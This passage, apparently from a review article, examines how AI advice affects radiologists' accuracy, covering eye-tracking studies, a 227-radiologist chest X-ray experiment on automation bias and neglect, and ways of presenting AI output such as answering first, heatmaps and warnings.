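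The researchers also sorted the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, and found no significant change in any category. The narrower search therefore did not measurably increase the number of cancers that radiologists never looked at, although the study was not designed to include many AI errors.

AI does not always narrow the search. In the chest X-ray study, when the AI's boxes were shown, radiologists looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer. Those figures cover only X-rays with a correct box, and the session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may just have been slower at the start.

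### When a narrower search helps

A reader with about 30 seconds for each mammogram can look longer at one region only by looking less at others. Spending more time on a region the AI has marked gives the reader a better chance of recognizing a cancer there, but leaves less time to find one elsewhere. A low-risk category similarly saves time on healthy women but may lead the reader to hurry past a cancer that the AI has missed.

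This habit was much more likely to do harm in the Nottingham study than in the Nijmegen one. In Nottingham, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers because the researchers had deliberately included its mistakes. In Nijmegen, the AI alone did better than the radiologists did with its help. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard who studies visual search, pointed out that the AI's makers could have set it to flag all 75 cancers while clearing half of the healthy women. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, he concluded that the radiologists "could have had more faith in this AI". If the Nottingham readers had put more faith in theirs, they would have missed even more cancers.

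The effect of AI on readers' overall sensitivity depends heavily on the mix of cases. If readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI misses, as in Nottingham, and the AI misses 35% of cancers, as it did in that test set, they would have to gain about 17 points on the other cancers to keep overall sensitivity unchanged. They would have to gain less than four points if the AI missed only 10%. The Nijmegen radiologists gained 5.5 points across all cancers.

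Taib and colleagues recommend that makers adjust their software to miss fewer cancers without adding marks, since readers took longer over cases with many marks. Lowering a program's cut-off for marking a region finds more cancers but also produces more false marks, so the program would have to become more accurate to achieve both aims.

The explanation that readers overlook cancers the AI missed because they search less of the breast still combines results from two separate experiments. The Nijmegen researchers measured how much of the breast radiologists covered, but did not separately report sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed. The Nottingham researchers reported that sensitivity, but their main gaze result was a lower fixation rate, and readers can fixate less often while covering the same area. A direct test would measure coverage and missed cancers on the same mammograms, include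 enough AI errors for a meaningful analysis, and vary the order of the sessions.

Both test sets also had a much higher proportion of women with cancer than ordinary screening does. Half of the women in the Nijmegen study had cancer, as did two-thirds in the Nottingham study. Hall (2025) quotes Wolfe's warning that people miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, so readers in a clinic may search less thoroughly than these readers did, even before they see a reassuring AI result. Most of their cases would also be low risk, the kind that the Nijmegen radiologists read faster with AI.

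## The chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated how much weight radiologists reading chest X-rays gave to an AI's result and how much they should have given it, neither of which the eye-tracking researchers measured. The team, led by economists at MIT, released the paper in 2023 and revised it in August 2026. They concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. This was the opposite of what happened when inexperienced radiologists followed made-up suggestions about mammograms. The AI still misled the chest X-ray readers in some cases, because they also overlooked how much of its evidence they had already seen themselves.

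### Three designs

The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, they used a slider to rate how probable each finding was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

The AI gave a probability for each of 14 common findings and did not mark where on the image they were. The clinical history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can matter a good deal because a cloudy area in the lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. The AI used only the image, so radiologists with the history had information that the AI lacked.

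The researchers used three designs, each of which made up for a weakness in another:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each of the four conditions, in random order, with no patient seen twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

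The first design supplied most of the radiologists, but only the other two could show how the same radiologist would have read an X-ray without the AI. In the third, the reading with AI always came second, so practice could have affected the result, as it could in the Nottingham study. The second design avoided this by varying the order. Its two-week washout was only half as long as the FDA recommends, but it seems to have worked, because radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it but not when they had seen it in an earlier session. Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, registered this design in advance as a way to study "automation bias or neglect".

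Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 X-rays with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with these specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The specialists judged these present in 14.7% of cases.

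### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided probability estimate reached 0.88. So most of the radiologists could have improved by copying the AI, and improved more by sensibly combining its prediction with their own.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities toward them but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Without the AI, their probabilities differed from its predictions by about 21 percentage points on average, and seeing the predictions reduced that gap by 18.3%. Accuracy was measured against specialists' judgments, with a finding counted as 100% if the specialists judged it present and 0% if they did not. The radiologists' probabilities were off by an average of 22.6 points without the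 AI and 0.3 points more with it. The standard error of that change was 0.4 points, which rules out an average improvement of much more than half a point. The radiologists also took 4% longer with the AI.

Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the deviation by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists have useful information that the AI does not use. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the specialists who set the standard had the same history, and people who have read the same notes tend to agree more, whether or not the notes make them more accurate. In one of the paper's many checks, the researchers replaced the specialists' standard with one built from other participants' readings of the X-ray alone, and history then made no significant difference.

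The AI's advantage also depends on the standard. Judged against the other participants instead of the specialists, it beat 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had the history. This comparison may be unfair to the AI, since the participants probably share habits that the specialists do not. The average effect of giving radiologists the AI ranged from a gain of 0.6 points, when the researchers used the specialists' average probability as the right answer, to a loss of 1.9 points, when they used the other participants' readings of the X-ray alone. None of these results comes near the improvement one would expect from the AI's own score.

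The choice of findings matters less, because average accuracy also did not improve on the larger groups of findings that the 2022 registration named as its primary outcomes, including the group of all findings the AI covered.

### When the AI helped and when it harmed

The average effect was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction gave assessments closer to those of the specialists. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, their assessments moved further away and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Too few predictions were above 80% to give a clear result.

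The researchers also grouped the readings by what the radiologist had thought without the AI. The AI improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent. One would expect this if the confident radiologists gave up sound opinions because of doubtful predictions.

However, regression to the mean would have produced some of this second pattern even if the AI had no effect. A radiologist who first said 2% will tend to give a higher figure the second time, which is usually less accurate because most findings are absent. For the same reason, a radiologist who first said 50% will usually become more accurate by moving towards the average of 23%. Dividing the results by the AI's prediction is more trustworthy, because that prediction was the same in every reading.

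The way the researchers measured accuracy could also make middling predictions look harmful. Suppose the radiologist's and the AI's evidence together imply a 20% chance of disease in each of 100 X-rays, and 20 of them do show it. A radiologist who reports 10% every time is off by 26 percentage points on average, while one who correctly reports 20% is off by 32, so a radiologist who sensibly raised a probability would seem to have become less accurate. To test whether this explains the harm, the researchers estimated what an ideal reader would have reported with the same evidence. The ideal reader's deviation would have fallen substantially with the AI, so the measure alone cannot explain why the radiologists' deviation did not fall.

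### A model of how a reader uses the AI

The ideal reader follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest when expressed in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The reader multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the new evidence. If the AI gives a particular prediction three times as often for X-rays with the disease as for X-rays without it, that prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3.

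The AI and the radiologist are looking at the same image, so if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow, and the AI's prediction is high because of that shadow, the prediction adds very little. The right likelihood ratio compares only those X-rays that would have looked the same to this radiologist. Among them, the AI's prediction might be only 1.2 times as common when the disease is present as when it is absent.

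Agarwal and colleagues adapted a model by the economist David Grether, which gives each source of evidence its own weight. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the reader's own evidence)

Here b is the weight on the AI and d is the weight on the reader's own evidence. The ideal reader has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap. A reader with b = 0 ignores the AI.

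The researchers define automation bias as b > d, meaning that the reader gives more weight to the AI than to their own evidence, and automation neglect as b < d. These definitions are narrower than the usual one because they describe only the relative weights a reader gives across many cases, so a reader with automation neglect can still make particular errors by following the AI.

Signal dependence neglect is a separate mistake in which a reader treats the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen, and so uses the likelihood ratio of 3 when 1.2 would be correct. It can occur together with either automation bias or automation neglect.

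The researchers prove that a reader whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight (b below 1, with d = 1) will on average do at least as well with it as without it. Such a reader adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. A reader who ignores the overlap may adjust it too far, or even in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a radiologist sees a shadow of a kind that the AI usually rates at 70%, and the AI gives this one 40%. That rating is mildly reassuring, so the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap raises it instead, because 40% would be a reason for concern on an average X-ray.

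### Too little trust and a wrong decision

An invented example shows how the weights and the overlap work together. A radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of disease and will order follow-up if the chance is above 15%. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, but only 1.2 given what the radiologist has already seen. The prediction should therefore raise the odds from 1/9 to 1.2/9, a probability of 11.8%. This is still below 15%, so the radiologist should not order follow-up.

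Now suppose the radiologist gives the AI half the proper weight but ignores the overlap. Halving the weight means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, and the square root of 3 is about 1.73. The odds become 1.73/9, or 16.1%, so the radiologist orders an unnecessary test. The table compares this radiologist with others who start from the same 10% and give their own evidence full weight:

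| Reader | Weight on the AI (b) | Likelihood ratio used | Final probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1.2 | 11.8% | No |
| Under-weights the AI, allows for the overlap | 0.5 | 1.2 | 10.9% | No |
| Under-weights the AI, ignores the overlap | 0.5 | 3 | 16.1% | Yes |
| Over-weights the AI, allows for the overlap | 3 | 1.2 | 16.1% | Yes |
| Gives the AI full weight, ignores the overlap | 1 | 3 | 25.0% | Yes |

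The third and fourth readers give the same answer, but the third trusts the AI too little and the fourth trusts it too much. An observer who saw only their decisions would conclude that both over-rely on it. Advice to trust the AI less would help the fourth reader. The third reader already gives the AI too little weight, and reducing it further would waste the AI's help on cases where it adds new information. This reader needs to know which predictions merely repeat what is already visible.

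(The 15% threshold is a cautious one. From the radiologists' probabilities and follow-up decisions, the researchers estimated that the typical participant treated a false alarm as about half as costly as a missed finding. That implies a threshold of about 33%.)

### The estimated weights

To estimate b and d, the researchers used the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist had read the same X-ray with and without the AI. They could not observe directly what a radiologist had noticed in an image, so they inferred it from the probabilities that the radiologist gave without the AI. They then compared three versions of the model, using a statistic that is lower when a version fits the data better:

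| How readers treat the overlap | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| They allow for it, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| They allow for it, across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits much better than the others. With b = 0.26, a radiologist treats a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 3 as if the ratio were about 1.3. By coincidence, the estimated weights would also take the radiologist in the example from 10% to 16.1%, but only part of that rise comes from the AI. Because d is below 1, the radiologist slightly discounts their own evidence, which alone would raise 10% to 12.6%.

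The first version also reproduces how radiologists responded when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. They gave higher probabilities with the prediction than without it, while the ideal reader would have given lower ones. A reader who under-weighted the AI but allowed for the overlap would also have given lower probabilities, but the drop would have been smaller than the ideal reader's.

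The model predicts that radiologists who ignore the overlap will move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings the AI increased their deviation by 4.2 points. In another 25.1%, it predicts that they will move in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced their deviation by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, it predicts that they will move in the right direction but might overshoot, and their deviation rose by 3.2 points. Across all readings, these changes nearly cancel out. The model correctly predicts whether deviation rises or falls in each group, but the changes it predicts are much smaller (a rise of 2.3 points, a fall of 1.8 and a rise of 0.1).

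The researchers also tested whether radiologists reported whichever probability was higher, their own or the AI's, perhaps because they feared being sued for ruling something out. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study had described that kind of pressure. But radiologists in this experiment lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, so they cannot have been following that rule.

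The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they under-weighted the AI. Radiologists' unaided probabilities were too high on average, so in one check the researchers corrected them to match how often the specialists found the condition. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, but the weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own evidence. With these weights, radiologists under-reacted to both sources by about the same amount, and automation neglect almost disappears. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

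It is also unclear why the radiologists behaved as they did. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's numbers meant. The second explanation is worth considering because the AI's probabilities seem to have been too high. They averaged about 31% in the first design, roughly twice the share of findings that the specialists judged present. A radiologist who took a prediction of 30% at face value would have had reason to raise a low estimate, even though the AI's record would have justified a smaller increase or none.

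### Dividing the work between radiologists and the AI

If radiologists use the AI poorly, giving it to them for every case may not be the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. The system uses the AI's initial prediction to choose among the three. The researchers assumed that involving a radiologist costs $10, roughly what they paid per patient, and that the AI costs nothing. The best assignment depends on the cost of missing a finding.

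For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over more of the cases in which the AI's prediction is uncertain, up to 51% of all cases, and should read most of them without seeing the prediction. Few cases should go to radiologists who see the prediction, because it mainly helped them when the AI was confident, and in those cases the AI did better alone.

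An unaided radiologist reading every case makes errors equivalent to 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases, counting a false alarm as less serious than a miss. The best division of cases produces fewer errors and saves $4.90 per case in radiologists' time. This result comes directly from the experimental readings, so it holds even if the updating model is wrong, but it depends on how radiologists behave now. If they correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction, they should see the prediction in many more cases, although 21% of cases would still go to the AI alone even if a miss cost $10,000.

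The calculation is seriously limited because it treats one finding at a time. The experiment's reporting form covered more than 100 possible findings, but the AI made predictions for only 14. If a radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway to check for the others, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little time. The policy suits cases where the referring doctor has one clear question. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew that the system sent them only the cases that were hard for the AI.

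Other researchers have begun to use the data for the same problem. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) poses the same choice between AI, radiologist and both, using only the readings made without clinical history. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) reports that the AI beat the radiologists in only some cases, and that its guidance helped them in only some. That leaves more room for radiologists to work with the AI, if someone can tell in advance which cases would benefit.

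### An older AI and little practice with it

The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that its developers at Stanford had trained on 224,316 X-rays, reduced to 320 by 320 pixels. Current models are more capable, and a better one would probably raise the share of cases that the AI should decide alone. It is harder to predict whether radiologists would use a better model more effectively, because they might give it more weight, but its findings could also overlap more with what they had already seen in the same image. The 324 patients also came from Stanford. None of their X-rays had been in the training data, but the AI may still have performed better on them than it would at another hospital.

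The radiologists worked remotely on past cases, and no patient depended on their answers. Most of them came from companies that read images remotely for hospitals, so the setting resembled their usual work. They agreed with the specialists about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients did. The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy.

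The radiologists' lack of practice with this AI is a bigger limitation. Before starting, they read about its performance, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions and answered comprehension questions. About 60% had used some AI tool before, but none had used this one long enough to learn where it tended to go wrong.

Radiologists' use of an AI in a hospital can change a great deal over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a large health system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. A study of only the first few weeks would have given a poor idea of how they worked later.

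Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the rate may have fallen to 12% because the radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or because they started to defer to it. The study measured agreement and not accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between the two or show that practice corrects automation neglect. The software also became better integrated with the radiologists' other tools over the period, which may have made its findings easier to check. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

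### Which radiologists gained

Radiologists in the X-ray experiment also differed. On the two main findings, 48% became more accurate with the AI and the rest did not. If a hospital could tell in advance who would benefit, it could give the AI only to them. In 2024 Feiyang Yu and colleagues, including all four of the original researchers, tried to identify those radiologists in advance, using 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings that had an AI prediction.

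The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3. These changes are fairly large, since average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal overall, the range was much wider, from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from the AI, either separately or together. In the mammography and aneurysm experiments, experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but those researchers had selected or invented the AI's errors. Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually right. Experienced radiologists could resist its errors better and still gain no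 more overall, for instance if they also ignored more of its good advice.

Radiologists' skill without the AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. When Yu and colleagues used the same readings to measure both skill and the AI's effect, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. Each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points of extra benefit, and the result was highly significant. But this was regression to the mean again. Some radiologists looked unskilled only because they had been unlucky without the AI, so they would tend to do better in the readings with AI even if it didn't help them. The same effect may explain the British finding that CAD hindered the most skilled readers.

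They removed this false correlation by split sampling, which uses different patients to measure skill and the effect of the AI. For each patient, they calculated the radiologist's skill from all the other patients. Bad luck on one X-ray then couldn't affect both measures, and the relationship was no longer significant.

The AI's accuracy predicted its effect better than anything about the radiologists. When its prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average probability, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 16.8 points. Predictions that far off were rare, with 371 assessments in that group compared with 176,130 in the first, and the X-rays involved may have been unusual. Still, the AI's worst errors made radiologists' assessments worse, even though radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average.

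Martin (2026) returned to the question of skill in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, with all 227 radiologists. He also measured calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 85% of the time is badly calibrated. Like Yu and colleagues, he used one set of patients to measure these traits and another to measure the AI's effect.

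Skill alone narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). When Martin considered the two traits together, both mattered. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. This makes sense, because a radiologist needs room to improve and also has to recognize when to accept help. Weak radiologists who do not know that they are weak may therefore be the least likely to benefit from the AI, even though they may have the most to gain.

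These associations are modest, and they were not significant among 140 radiologists similar to the group Yu and colleagues studied. The measure of accuracy is also fairly crude. Martin counted a radiologist as right if their probability fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists', and accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. But most of the 15 findings are rare, so someone who called them all absent would have scored about 94%.

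## Changes to how and when AI advice is shown

Software will keep making some errors, and in the experiments above those errors swayed some readers badly and others hardly at all. Researchers have therefore tested whether a hospital can limit the harm by changing how it presents the software's advice. A hospital could have readers record their own opinion first, leave the AI's result out of the patient's file, add explanations, show confidence scores or warnings, or train readers on the software's mistakes.

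Any of these might also lead readers to ignore good advice. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases, and a measure raises readers' accuracy by h points when the AI is wrong but lowers it by g points when the AI is right. The measure raises accuracy overall only if:

(1 − p) × h > p × g

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, readers must gain more than nine points on wrong advice for every point they lose on right advice. (This counts all errors equally. A hospital might accept a worse bargain if the errors it prevents are missed cancers.)

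The 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes reliance on AI as a spectrum from aversion to automation bias, with the best results somewhere in between. If a change to how or when advice is shown only makes readers rely on AI more or less, it swaps one kind of error for another. A better change would help readers tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and a study can detect that only if it reports how they respond to both.

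### Recording an opinion first

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who has already recorded an opinion can compare it with the AI's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked a button to see the AI's and could revise theirs. The researchers treated the majority view of at least ten other radiologists as the right answer, and favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

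| Measure | AI shown from the start | Own answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported when the AI had flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

*For the findings on which the researchers expected least disagreement among radiologists.

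Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. By the calculation above, it would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than two-thirds of the time, and this one was right on about 94% of findings. But the differences are small compared with their standard errors, so even their direction is uncertain.

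The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. The AI's accuracy (94%), theirs (90%) and their rate of agreement (89%) imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. These radiologists avoided the AI's errors mainly by disregarding its advice, whether right or wrong, and they rated it as less useful than the other group did. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, which does not support the common objection that answering first takes longer.

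Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Kunar in which untrained readers missed fewer cancers when CAD marks appeared after they had searched the mammogram. Fogliato and colleagues review three other experiments. One found less reliance on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and the third found no difference.

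### Keeping the AI's result out of the patient's file

Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said that fear of a lawsuit can push radiologists to follow up AI findings they doubt. If the AI's result stays in the patient's file, it could be used as evidence against a radiologist who wrongly overruled it. Leaving the result out should make it legally safer for radiologists to disagree with the AI.

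Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, recruited six radiologists but excluded one who partly guessed the purpose of the experiment. The other five read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. A researcher made up the AI's answers, which were wrong for four patients with cancer and eight without. In one session, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. In the last session, the results stayed in the file and the supposed AI also drew a box around anything it labelled abnormal.

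| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless follow-ups when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong advice did a lot of harm, and leaving it out of the file prevented only a little of it. The difference was statistically significant for needless follow-ups (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Even the significant result is fragile. Five radiologists reading eight patients each make 40 readings per session, so a fall of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. In a simple paired test, a net difference of two readings would be far from significant.

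Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiment could be sued, so whether the AI's results are kept on file may matter more in a real hospital. But a hospital that deleted them would find it harder to learn how often the software was wrong or to investigate a missed cancer.

The box looks more promising. Radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers when the AI used boxes (p = 0.04), even though it had not boxed these cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays, so radiologists could pay more attention to the unmarked ones. The boxes also helped them find more cancers when the AI was right, so they may be one of the few measures that help both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, and the gain on the four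 cancers again amounts to two or three readings.

The researchers placed the AI's errors on cases that radiologists tended to get right. They argue that this probably made the harm look smaller than it would be in practice, since radiologists should be hardest to mislead on easy cases. But it also meant that the AI's errors could turn more right answers into wrong ones than a real AI's errors would have.

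### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation should help readers catch an error by showing what the AI responded to. A heatmap, for instance, colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. If it highlights the patient's shoulder, a diagnosis of pneumonia deserves little trust.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, put this to the test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Some of the AI predictions came from an ordinary model and some from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the image. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed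 as follows:

| AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased AI, and the 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which could have alerted the clinicians to the bias. These clinicians were not radiologists, who might have noticed more.

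An online experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for made-up AI advice on eight chest X-rays. Local explanations drew boxes around the features behind the diagnosis, while global explanations showed a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison. The advice was right for six of the eight X-rays. On those six, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, not a significant difference.

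Boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. That suggests the boxes increased trust rather than improving judgement, but more trust helps when the advice is usually right. If these figures are accurate, typical examples would be better only if the AI were right less than a quarter of the time. The physicians had opened each X-ray before the advice appeared, but did not have to record a diagnosis first. This first look seems to have given them little protection against wrong advice, though the experiment had no unaided readings to confirm this.

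Heatmaps did worse in a study of radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers three examinations each to interpret, all of the arm or hand. Participants judged every image first without a heatmap and then with one. At the end of each examination, they saw the AI's verdict, normal or abnormal, with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's pool of 21 examinations.

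The heatmap alone made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but on abnormal examinations it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, averaged across the two groups, a statistically significant fall. After readers saw the AI's verdict, their accuracy was 13.4 points higher than at the start when the AI was right and 4.8 points lower when it was wrong. Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers.

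Those figures probably overstate the gain from the AI's right verdicts and understate the loss from its wrong ones. They imply that participants would have gained even from an AI that was right 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Something else must have raised their scores, most likely the way Rainey and colleagues measured accuracy. Participants were scored first on single images, then on whole examinations after they had seen every image. Many participants also used their phones, and their accuracy at the start was only 52%.

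In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience, and each diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
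|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses do not support this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little more than the diagnosis. The ranked list did much worse, at 63% to 80%. (GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, so these comparisons are rough.)

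Part of the 12-point gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to write out its reasoning. The reasoning had no significant effect on cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but it still had an advantage over the other formats in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

Other studies of explanations have had equally mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps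 raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score can help clinicians spot errors only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. This was true in the lung pathology trial, although the pathologists could not see the AI's confidence. But the AI in the radiography study classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence. In the experiment with 220 physicians, the researchers assigned the confidence scores at random, so the scores could not have helped anyone spot an error.

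Readers may also respond more to a mark than to the score behind it. The veterinary software put a red triangle beside every finding with a score of 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those that scored between 55% and 59%, even though such close scores mean almost the same thing. Differences between the findings may explain some of this gap, but it was only about half as large among the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI (40% and 25%). Showing a score beside a mark may therefore do little to reduce the mark's effect.

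A hospital can also warn readers that the software makes mistakes. A mild warning did not stop Skitka's students from following most of their aid's wrong instructions. Kunar and Watson, psychologists at the University of Warwick, tested stronger wording in three experiments with 40 lay people each. Participants looked for masses that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. When there was a mass, a red box marked it correctly 60% of the time.

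Half of the participants in each experiment read about the benefits of the boxes and half about their costs. The mild warning told people that the boxes could make them miss a cancer if they used them incorrectly. The strong one included the words "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The table compares people who read a warning with people who read about the benefits:

| Warning | Images with a mass | Misses when the box was in the wrong place | False alarms when a normal image had a box |
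|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | No difference | No difference |
| Strong | 50% | Fewer | Fewer |
| Strong | 10% | No difference | Fewer |

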